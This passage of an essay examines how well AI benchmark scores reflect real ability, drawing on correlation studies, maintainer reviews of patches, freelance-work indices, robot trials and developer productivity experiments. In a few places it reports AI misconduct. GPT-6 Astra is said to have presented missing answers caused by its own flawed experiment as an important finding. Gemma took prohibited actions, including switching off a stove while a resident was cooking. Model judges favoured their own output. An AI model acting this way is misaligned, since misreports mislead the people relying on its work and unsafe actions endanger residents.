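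| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark abilities are related | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor explanation, which fits and predicts well and is fairly simple. It supports both sides of the argument, since models differ both in a general ability, which rises with size, and in abilities specific to each benchmark. Independent factors predict unseen answers just as well, because a model's other answers on the same benchmark are enough to make good predictions, so the evidence for the general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks.

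Ranking models by the general factor can also change which ones are at the top. When Hardy and colleagues did this, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although the overall order changed much less.

Hardy and colleagues point out that leaderboard entries are often retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. If 1,000 entries descend from ten base models, a correlation across them may rest on little more than ten independent cases. Even unrelated developers train on much the same internet text and, as Krakauer notes, work to improve scores on the same known benchmarks. A developer who trains a model on mathematics, programming and customer service will raise all three scores, but may not improve the model at tasks that developers don't train for.

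### When tests share a format

The questions in Kearns's 19 sets are also all multiple choice, and some models may be better at choosing between options. Suppose general ability accounts for 40% of the variance in each score, skill with the format for 30%, and everything else for 30%. Two tests of different subjects in the same format will correlate at 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If the tests use different formats and skills with the two formats are unrelated, they will correlate at 0.4. With only one format, a researcher can't tell how much of the 0.7 is general ability.

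*AGC-Bench* (2026), a study of creativity, checked whether the way tests are scored could explain the correlations between them. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six creative domains, and it persisted when the researchers analysed each type of scoring separately, so no single type is responsible. But the tests within each type still share a way of scoring, so comparing models' scores under one type with their scores under another would be a stronger test.

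Haznitrama and colleagues did vary the format, giving ten models three psychological tests in different versions. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks. Scores on the picture version of one test, which asks for the missing piece of a pattern, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09, though with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

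The answer format also mattered. The researchers asked the models to solve 200 text-based patterns either by choosing from eight options or by writing the answer.

| Model | Choosing an answer | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last to first when the same problems came without answer options. Its five-point lead over Grok could be chance, but it had trailed by 15 points with the options. Three models are too few to establish how common such reversals are, though they do show that a ranking can depend on the format of the problems.

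Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a large general component in benchmark scores and a borderline second one. Models score highly on the second if they are good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. Their mathematics scores would therefore be a somewhat inaccurate guide to their skill with tools.

### From 90% to 10% with the same ranking

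Even a perfect correlation would leave a gap in the argument, because it concerns the order of the models and not how often they succeed. Suppose five models differ only in a single ability g, and each has a chance of success of

1 / (1 + e^−(g − d))

on a benchmark of difficulty d. Here a general ability exists by construction. Let d be 0 for the first benchmark and 4.4 for the second.

| Model | Ability g | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
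|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 93% | 14% |
| B | 2.4 | 92% | 12% |
| C | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| D | 2.0 | 88% | 8% |
| E | 1.8 | 86% | 7% |

The ranking is identical, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.98, and the first principal component accounts for 99% of the variance. Yet every model has gone from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing. This fall of about 80 points doesn't affect the correlation, because calculating it subtracts each benchmark's average.

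A buyer who knows only that model C scored 90% on the first benchmark can correctly predict that it will come third on the second. To predict its score of 10%, the buyer also has to know how difficult the second benchmark is. The buyer therefore can't work out q, the success rate on untested kinds of task, from a correlation alone.

Real benchmarks vary just as widely in difficulty. In Shi and colleagues' collection, the best models exceed 90% on 13 of the 54 benchmarks. The researchers also picked 82 hard tasks from the collection to make the Harbor-Index, on which no system they tested scored above 30%. The low scores are partly due to how they chose the tasks, since they kept only those that three leading models mostly failed. In robotics, even the ranking of models can change from one set of tasks to another. For example, π0.5 outscored a reasoning model on LIBERO but did worse than it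 on new tasks.

Combining many benchmarks into one index doesn't remove the difficulty. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares such indices to IQ. It argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals between scores, so a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as one from 85 to 100. The Epoch Capabilities Index can turn a general score into an expected percentage on a particular benchmark, but only by using a curve fitted to other models' results on that benchmark, so it can't do this for a task that no model has tried.

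### Predicting scores on tests a model hasn't taken

Defenders of general ability can answer much of this with successful predictions. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Fewer than a quarter of the possible scores were available, and the aim was to predict the rest. Their method first converts percentages to log-odds, which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. It then describes each model by two numbers, u and v, and each benchmark by two weights, a and b. Apart from an adjustment for averages, the predicted log-odds are

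au + bv.

The known scores determine the numbers and weights that fit best, and the formula fills in the missing scores. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation in the complete parts of the table. Given a model's results on five benchmarks, the method predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. In a harder test on 27 newly released models, the method used only data from before each model's release and five of the model's own scores, and its median error was 4.8 points.

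These predictions cover scores as well as rankings, and some are for models that didn't exist when the other data appeared. They also suggest a way to assess agents with fewer tests. If ten household robots have already tried making beds, an evaluator might estimate an eleventh robot's success from its scores on other chores.

The ten earlier trials are essential, though. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models, and those scores provide the information about difficulty. Their method can predict a new model's results on an old test, but a reader of a narrow benchmark often needs to predict an existing agent's results on a kind of task that nobody has tested. Their table also mostly covers mathematics, programming, tool use and knowledge. They caution that running a benchmark can still reveal how a model handles new kinds of data.

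Kearns tried a different kind of extrapolation, from weaker models to stronger ones. For each of the 19 question sets, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, fitted how those abilities related to the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out set, and used that relationship to predict the top 20%. The average squared error rose from 0.86 on the lower scores to 1.16 on the top ones. Predictions from model size alone had a much larger error, 3.56, so the other sets helped predict the held-out one.

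### Evidence that would reach further

A stronger test would hold out a whole family of benchmarks. In Zhu's analysis, that could be all four economic benchmarks, and in a study of agents, it could be every task that involves a robot or a conversation with a customer. If scores on written questions still predicted success on the held-out family, a shared format could not easily explain it. The models should come from the same few months and from separate lines of development, so that differences in age or a shared lineage don't produce the correlation.

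The researchers should also predict success rates before any agent attempts the hidden tasks. They would need to estimate difficulty from the tasks themselves, for example from the number of steps or how long a person takes. Correctly predicting that an agent will succeed in 40% of its attempts to make a bed would be much better evidence than correctly predicting that it will beat a rival.

The sample should include agents that were trained heavily on the benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on ALFWorld, its score there rose sharply, but its average success in the other three environments fell. If one ability determined all four scores, they should have risen together. A benchmark may measure general ability well among agents that were never trained on it, but poorly for an agent trained to pass it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses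 this problem by training every model on the test task before comparing them. That makes the ranking fairer but doesn't show how the models would do on a task that none of them has been trained on.

An evaluator can measure breadth directly instead of inferring it from a hidden ability. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a model's generality as its expected success across a distribution of tasks, which is the same quantity as the universe score. They argue that an evaluator can estimate generality without deciding whether a single "intelligence" produces it. The evaluator still needs a defined domain of tasks to sample from.

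Studies of general ability in robots would need a fair number of independent systems. If 20 independent household robots showed a correlation of 0.79 between their scores on putting things away and making beds, the 95% interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.91. With ten robots, it would run from about 0.32 to 0.95, which would hardly distinguish a strong general ability from a modest overlap in skills.

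## Expert judgement of work that passed or failed a benchmark

Correlations between benchmark scores can't reveal a fault that the scores share. If two benchmarks both give credit for work that nobody would use, their rankings may still agree perfectly. Researchers can look for such faults by asking experts who would have to use an agent's work to judge it by their own standard, then comparing those verdicts with the automatic score.

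In the simplest version, experts judge the agent's work after a program has marked it, so only the standard changes. In Kane's terms, this tests the scoring link.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a direct comparison of this kind using SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark draws on 12 open-source projects, whose maintainers review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official code. METR recruited four maintainers from three of these projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool).

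The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, that five language models had written for 95 tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches written by people, without telling them which patches came from people and which from models. The maintainers accepted 68% of the 47, although the projects had previously merged all of them.

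That figure may be low partly because the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks on the old code, and because reviewers disagree about style. METR treats 68% as a perfect score and divides each model's merge rate by it, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets 50%.

On this adjusted scale, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps are enough to work out the approximate averages behind them. If s is the average test score and g the average merge rate, then

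s − g = 34.9 and s − g/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives an s of about 58% and a g of about 23%. The tests accepted a solution to 58% of the tasks, while the maintainers would have merged one for 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Of the AI patches that passed the tests, they would have merged about two in five.

The tests clearly overstated how often these models produced acceptable work, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the adjustment depends on 47 human patches. That sample is compatible with a true acceptance rate of 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap appeared in all three projects, and it was about as large when METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met.

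METR also found, on much weaker evidence, that merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release. For scikit-learn, merge rates improved faster than test scores.

### Working code that a project won't accept

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. The benchmark's tests were supposed to catch both kinds of failure. A third group of patches worked, but their code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

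The third reason became more important as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of mergeable patches hardly rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Most of the further gain in mergeable patches with Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from better code quality. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on similar numbers of tasks (61, 60 and 63), so test scores alone would not show that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

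Construct underrepresentation can come from a narrow task vocabulary, which leaves out kinds of task, or from a narrow check, which leaves out part of what it takes to do each task well. Adding more kinds of task doesn't fix a narrow check if they all come with the same sort of check, and the effects of the two problems combine. The household robot that scored 95% on a list covering 40% of the domain could have an overall success rate anywhere between 38% and 98%. If the people living in the house would accept only 80% of the work that passed the check, its success rate on the list falls to 76%, and the limits on its overall rate become 30% and 90%.

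METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises after a maintainer comments. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with quality and conventions. But METR also helped the models by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests and by removing leftover debugging files before the review. All five models are now well behind the best, so the 24-point gap may not hold in late 2026.

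### Tests that pass nothing and fail good work

An automatic check can also reject work that an expert would accept. If experts would accept a share a of the attempts that pass the check and a share b of those that fail it, the agent's success rate by their standard is

sa + (1 − s)b.

The score overstates ability when more attempts are wrongly passed than wrongly failed, and understates it when the reverse is true. A high score has more room to overstate ability than to understate it, since a score of 90% could be up to 90 points too high but at most 10 points too low.

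METR estimated b from the 31 patches that had failed the tests. These patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a good patch on only one of them. Taking b as 1/27 raises the merge rate from about 23% to 24%, so nearly all the error in that study came from tests passing bad patches.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a more extreme case in the airline part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Some customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse, leaving the airline's database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty answer to every request also leaves the database unchanged, and the benchmark credited such an agent with passing 38% of the tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%, so it must have failed some tasks that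 an agent could pass by doing nothing.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish outcome validity, meaning that a positive result should show that the agent completed the task, from task validity, meaning that completing the task should require the ability in question. The airline tasks lack task validity, because the do-nothing agent can pass without being able to read a ticket rule. Of ten popular agent benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests low-level code for graphics processors, overstated the rate at which agents wrote correct code by 31 percentage points, because its tests covered too narrow a range of inputs.

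They also cite errors that understate agents' competence. Limits on how often an agent could contact WebArena's websites stopped agents from finishing some tasks, and on another benchmark, hidden assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%.

Expert screening reduces errors in a benchmark but doesn't remove them. Three software developers from a pool of 93 reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI still estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the tests it had audited in the benchmark rejected correct solutions.

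OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to each project's code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

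Three of the four common faults can cause good work to fail: tests that demand a particular implementation, hidden requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and instructions that contradict the tests. The fourth is a test that checks too little, which lets incomplete work pass. The engineers found this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or a little over a quarter of those they considered broken. Most of the faults therefore made agents look worse than they were.

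Yet the best score on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about 10% of the benchmark. Weak tests explain some of those passes. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the project's real solution in training. A score near 80% can therefore include both undeserved passes and undeserved failures, and a reader can't tell from the percentage alone which are more common.

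OpenAI says the tests are strict because open-source developers wrote each one to check a particular change, which the project's members had often discussed at length. The developers did not intend the tests to accept every correct solution from someone who missed that discussion.

### Writing a maintainer's standard into the check

METR's maintainers had to read every patch, which is too slow for routine testing. Maintainers can instead write down their standard once, so that software can apply it to any number of agents. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for 36 projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each.

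A maintainer lists the criteria for a task and marks some as blockers, faults that would stop a merge whatever else the patch does well. The score for the task is

B × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_kr_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where r is 1 if the patch meets a criterion and 0 if not, w is the weight of that criterion, and B is 1 if the patch clears every blocker and 0 otherwise.

One task asks the agent to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. A user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will move. The maintainer counted this as a blocker, so the patch scored zero, although a test of the program's current behaviour would have passed it.

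Some criteria are ordinary tests and others limit which files the agent may change. A language model judges readability. Software also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the fault. To reduce false rejections, a language model can adjust the maintainer's tests to fit the names the agent chose. Each author tries to earn a good score with bad work, then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria reject it.

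Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October, with 43% more blockers and more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent can infer from the code. For example, if the instructions describe a bug that also exists in similar code nearby, a thorough agent fixes it in both places.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
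|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between best and worst widened from 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Cognition changed the tasks as well as the standard, so these shifts are not clear evidence that the stricter standard exposed weaknesses the earlier version had missed. The reference solutions alter 89% more lines of code on average, and the tasks come from 55% more projects.

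The number of blockers alone could also explain part of the wider range. Suppose one agent clears any given blocker 95% of the time and another 85%, independently of the rest. If a task has seven blockers, the first agent clears them all 70% of the time and the second 32%. With ten blockers, those rates fall to 60% and 20%. The stronger agent's success rate drops by about a seventh and the weaker agent's by well over a third, although neither faces a new kind of requirement.

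The choice of tasks to average matters at least as much as the standard. In the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Progress on the new version has also been fast. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 49.1% by November.

### Freelance projects and a reasonable client

Criteria written in advance work less well when quality is hard to specify. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried detailed criteria for freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and product designs. They found that work could meet every criterion and still fall below a professional standard, so they had people judge each piece as a whole.

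The index contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. Each comes with the client's brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished version. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An evaluator compares the agent's version with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's version meets this standard.

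When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By June 2026, the best was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points, so the lead over the other two is far too large to be chance. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 by only four points, so a reader of those scores would not have expected a 20-point gap on freelance work.

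The best model scored 47.6% on GDPval in 2025, far above the early result of 2.5% on the index. Experts compared agents' work with professionals' work in both cases, so automatic grading can't explain the gap, but the tasks differ. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that the index takes its tasks from real projects, while experts devised those in GDPval. Mazeika and colleagues add that GDPval concentrates on writing, web research and administrative tasks common to many professions, whereas a freelance project requires a complete product. The standard also differs somewhat, since a client can reject work for one serious flaw that an expert comparing two documents might forgive.

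Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because almost all the work they saw was unacceptable. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of submissions at random would agree on

0.975² + 0.025² = 95%

of them. The figure therefore provides little evidence about how consistently people judge close cases, which must be far more common now that an agent succeeds on two projects in five.

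The 41.3% rate also doesn't measure the share of freelance work that an agent can do, because every project counts equally, though some cost over $10,000. If the projects that Claude Fable 5.2 completed were the cheapest ones, they would represent at most about 14% of the total value. The projects also cover only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories that require physical work, a long wait for results or a format unsuited to their reviewing software. These exclusions included back-end programming, which agents might do well. They also removed projects that require contact with other people, which might be harder for agents.

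### One organization's own work

The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff who do this work for a living marked the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

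This 65% is the share of criteria met, not of tasks completed. Epoch would hand a task over at 100%, and it would have rejected or returned all the work that earned these averages. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that allowed the models under test too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. This work could easily have passed a check that required only a completed experiment and a written result.

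Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a second round in November, none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, yet the two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 on the index was a record when *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced it.

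The earlier round showed a different mismatch: GPT-6 Astra ranked above Claude Fable 5.1 on the index in October but only matched it on the tasks. The correlation studies found that an index can predict other benchmark scores well, but it can still miss differences that matter to an employer.

The 17-point gap between the two models is more reliable the less it varied from task to task. With 11 tasks, as in October, a standard deviation of 20 points would give the average gap a margin of error of about 13 points. A standard deviation of 30 points would raise the margin to 20, and chance could then explain the result.

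Using models as judges would make larger samples affordable, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Mazeika and colleagues ruled out automatic judging in 2025 because agents at the time could not open and examine the files.

### Judges, standards and the choice of tasks

An expert's verdict depends on who the expert is. In METR's study, Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so nobody can tell whether a high rejection rate there reflects the project's standards or the maintainer's own. In generalizability theory, the judge would be a facet, like the raters in the California science test. Unlike those raters, maintainers have no shared scoring guide, and they are consulted partly because each knows the requirements of a particular project.

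Standards also change, and METR expects that open-source projects may change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code. Maintainers might stop caring about readability if only agents will read the code, or might become stricter because they receive many more patches. A fall in acceptance between years could therefore mean worse work or stricter judges. Researchers can separate the two by resubmitting old patches alongside new ones, much as METR did with its 47. Even without agents, a project's past decisions are an imperfect guide to good work. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and in one case an automated audit found a security flaw in the merged version.

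Somebody still has to choose the tasks, and an expert's verdict on one piece of work doesn't extend to kinds of work that nobody submitted. Epoch's selection also leans towards tasks that models can't yet do. Staff dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps a test useful for tracking progress, but it also makes it more likely that no model will meet the standard on any remaining task. Hong and colleagues disclose the removal, and any estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do should count the chart as a success.

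A different choice of tasks can reverse the ranking of the same two models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. They chose fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact, and they think it is a mistake to choose fields by share of the economy, as GDPval does. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, though they rate Astra poor at software engineering. An employer whose work resembles Epoch's could reasonably choose a different model from one that designs chips, even if both consulted careful tests of professional work.

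## What happened when agents were put to use

Researchers usually choose the tasks in an evaluation, even when experts mark the agent's work by their own standard. When a household or company uses the agent, its users choose the tasks, and the agent works with whatever rooms or files they have. Its success may differ from its benchmark score because users ask for other kinds of task, but a poor camera or a dishonest customer can also be the cause. These explanations are easiest to tell apart when the same agents attempt the same task both in a benchmark and in use.

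### Finding a couch in six homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, made such a comparison with a small mobile robot. The robot starts in a home it has never seen and is told to find one of six kinds of object: a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. It succeeds if it stops within a metre of an object of that kind, and fails if it takes more than 200 steps or collides too many times.

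The researchers tried three ways of controlling the robot. The classical system builds a map, marks recognized objects on it, and heads for the nearest unexplored area. The modular system builds the same map, but a trained network chooses where to look, since a couch is more likely to be in some places than in others. The end-to-end system is a single network that turns camera images directly into movements, as a VLA does. Each system made 1,093 attempts in 20 simulated homes and, in the full trial, 60 attempts in six real homes.

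| System | Simulated homes | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, version used in the full trial | 48% | 23% |
| End-to-end, version with the best simulated score | 77% | 0% (ten attempts in one home) |

The drop from 77% to 23% that the paper's summary reports for end-to-end learning compares two different versions of the system. Gervet and colleagues trained four versions and tried each ten times in one home before the full trial. The versions scored 77%, 71%, 61% and 48% in simulation, and 0%, 0%, 10% and 30% respectively in the home. They used the last version in the other homes because it did best in the first, despite having the lowest simulated score. Ten attempts are too few to establish the order firmly, because a version that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%. The drop in the full trial is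 much better established, because 23% on 60 attempts has a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 35%, well below the 48% that the same version scored in simulation.

The robot had the same kind of task and the same six targets in both settings, so a narrow task vocabulary can't explain the loss. Gervet and colleagues trace it to the images. A recognition network trained on simulated images fell from 0.45 to 0.10 on a standard accuracy measure when they tested it on real ones. The modular system mostly avoided this problem because its recognition network was trained on real photographs and its exploration network takes only a map as input, which looks much the same for simulated and real homes.

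The modular system failed 18.6% of simulated attempts. In more than half of those failures it misidentified an object, often because the simulator's scan of the home was distorted. It never failed for that reason in a real home, where five of its six failures came from the depth sensor, which could be fooled by mirrors or register a doorway as blocked. The rise from 81% success in simulation to 90% in real homes could be chance, since the interval for the real homes runs from about 80% to 95%. The 90% also covers only finding things, so the robot may still be unable to do tasks with them, such as making a bed.

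### New layouts and unfamiliar requests

Those systems are several years old, and recent public figures for robots in occupied homes are scarce, so writers sometimes cite simulated results instead. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* cites a Stanford report in which the best team on BEHAVIOR-1K fully completed 12.4% of tasks, while the best method on RLBench, which has shorter and tidier tasks, averaged 89.4%. Both benchmarks are simulations, so the 88% is not a failure rate in real homes. The two scores also come from different systems, on tasks that differ in length and kind.

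*HomeLoop* (2026) also uses simulation, but it gives a cleaner comparison because it keeps the tasks the same and changes the home. Google's language model Gemma controls a household robot that works alongside connected devices. The researchers paired tasks with ten other homes and kept the 174 pairs that a scripted agent could complete, so every test was feasible. Gemma passed 73 of them (42.0%). If it had done as well on each task as it did in the main house, it would have passed 105 (60.3%).

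Gemma also took a prohibited action in 15 attempts in the new homes, compared with none in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where the researchers tested one cooking task, Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was using it. The evaluator needed more homes to find this mistake, because the cooking task was already on the list and adding task types to the main house might have missed it. The size of the loss is uncertain, since Gemma attempted each pairing of task and home once and the pairings reuse a small set of tasks.

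*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) keeps the robot the same and changes the requests, with five real-robot trials of each task. The VLA π0.5 put a named object where it was told to in 19 of 20 trials, including all five with a computer mouse. When the researchers asked for the thing that controls a cursor, it failed all five trials.

| Kind of request | Example | π0.5 | TiPToP | Pigey |
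|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named object | Put the mouse on the plate | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Object described by its use or associations | What fixes a mug (glue) | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Object chosen by comparison or condition | The smallest one | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The other two systems handled nearly all these requests, so the robot was capable of them. π0.5's failures seem much more likely to come from the narrow range of instructions it had practised. The researchers built Pigey and chose the requests, so its perfect scores are weaker evidence of how it would perform in households than π0.5's zeros are of π0.5's limits. In Tang and colleagues' real-robot trials, the success rate was 60% after simulated practice on the test tasks and 23% without it, which also suggests that practice matters.

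### Developers with and without AI

For software, the strongest evidence comes from an experiment that measured people's working time. METR (2026) describes the original trial, which ran from February to June 2025, and a follow-up. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each task, then compared how long the tasks took. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike on average, so a difference in time is unlikely to mean that one group was harder.

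Tasks in the AI group took 19% longer, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Developers in that group could still work by hand whenever they liked, so they must often have used AI where it didn't save them time.

An agent can slow work down and still get a respectable benchmark score. In a separate test by METR (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on open-source issues and passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of them, give or take 19 points. METR also checked for missing tests, poor documentation and hard-to-maintain code, and concluded that the automatic score overstated what the agent could do.

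Even taking the 38% at face value, whether the agent saves time depends on the work around it. Suppose a developer spends c hours instructing the agent, waiting and checking the result. With probability p the result is usable, and otherwise the developer does the task by hand in T hours. The expected time is

c + (1 − p)T,

which is less than T only if c is less than pT. With p at 0.38, the agent saves time only if instructing and checking take less than 38% of the time the task would take by hand. If they take 57%, the developer ends up 19% slower. The model is crude, because a failed attempt can still contain useful code, but it shows why a success rate alone can't settle whether an agent helps.

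This explanation doesn't require a new kind of task. The developers knew their projects well and had standards that nobody had written down for the agent. METR later found in its merge study that such standards can rule out working code. Missing context and the time spent checking the agent's work could therefore explain the 2025 slowdown at least as plausibly as a narrow task vocabulary.

### Why the follow-up understated the benefit

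METR began the second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial finished 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits finished 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, which removed people who expected AI to help them a lot. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI would cut from 20 hours to 2, for fear of having to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers found it hard to record their time because they worked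 on something else while an agent ran.

A little arithmetic shows how much the withheld tasks could matter. Suppose AI shortens the submitted tasks by 4% on average, and developers withhold a fifth of their tasks, on which AI would cut the time by 90%. The average saving per task over all their work is then

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 90% = 21%.

The one-fifth figure is invented, and few withheld tasks can be as extreme as the 2-hour example. But random assignment doesn't correct for withheld tasks, because it balances only the tasks that developers submit. In this experiment the missing tasks made the agent look less useful than it was, whereas people usually suspect that missing tasks make an agent look better.

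METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. Its author reached an overall figure of 20% by choosing values on the high side to explore what selection might have hidden.

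Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they introduce other errors. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For March 2025, respondents estimated that they produced 1.3 times as much value with AI, while developers in METR's trial during the same period worked more slowly with it. The groups and the questions differed, so both results could be right. Still, METR's staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group.

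METR is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better compliance, and trials that assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. It may also go back to giving developers fixed tasks. That would stop developers from withholding the tasks where AI helps most, but the researchers would again have to decide which tasks represent the job.

### From 79% to 25% in one workplace

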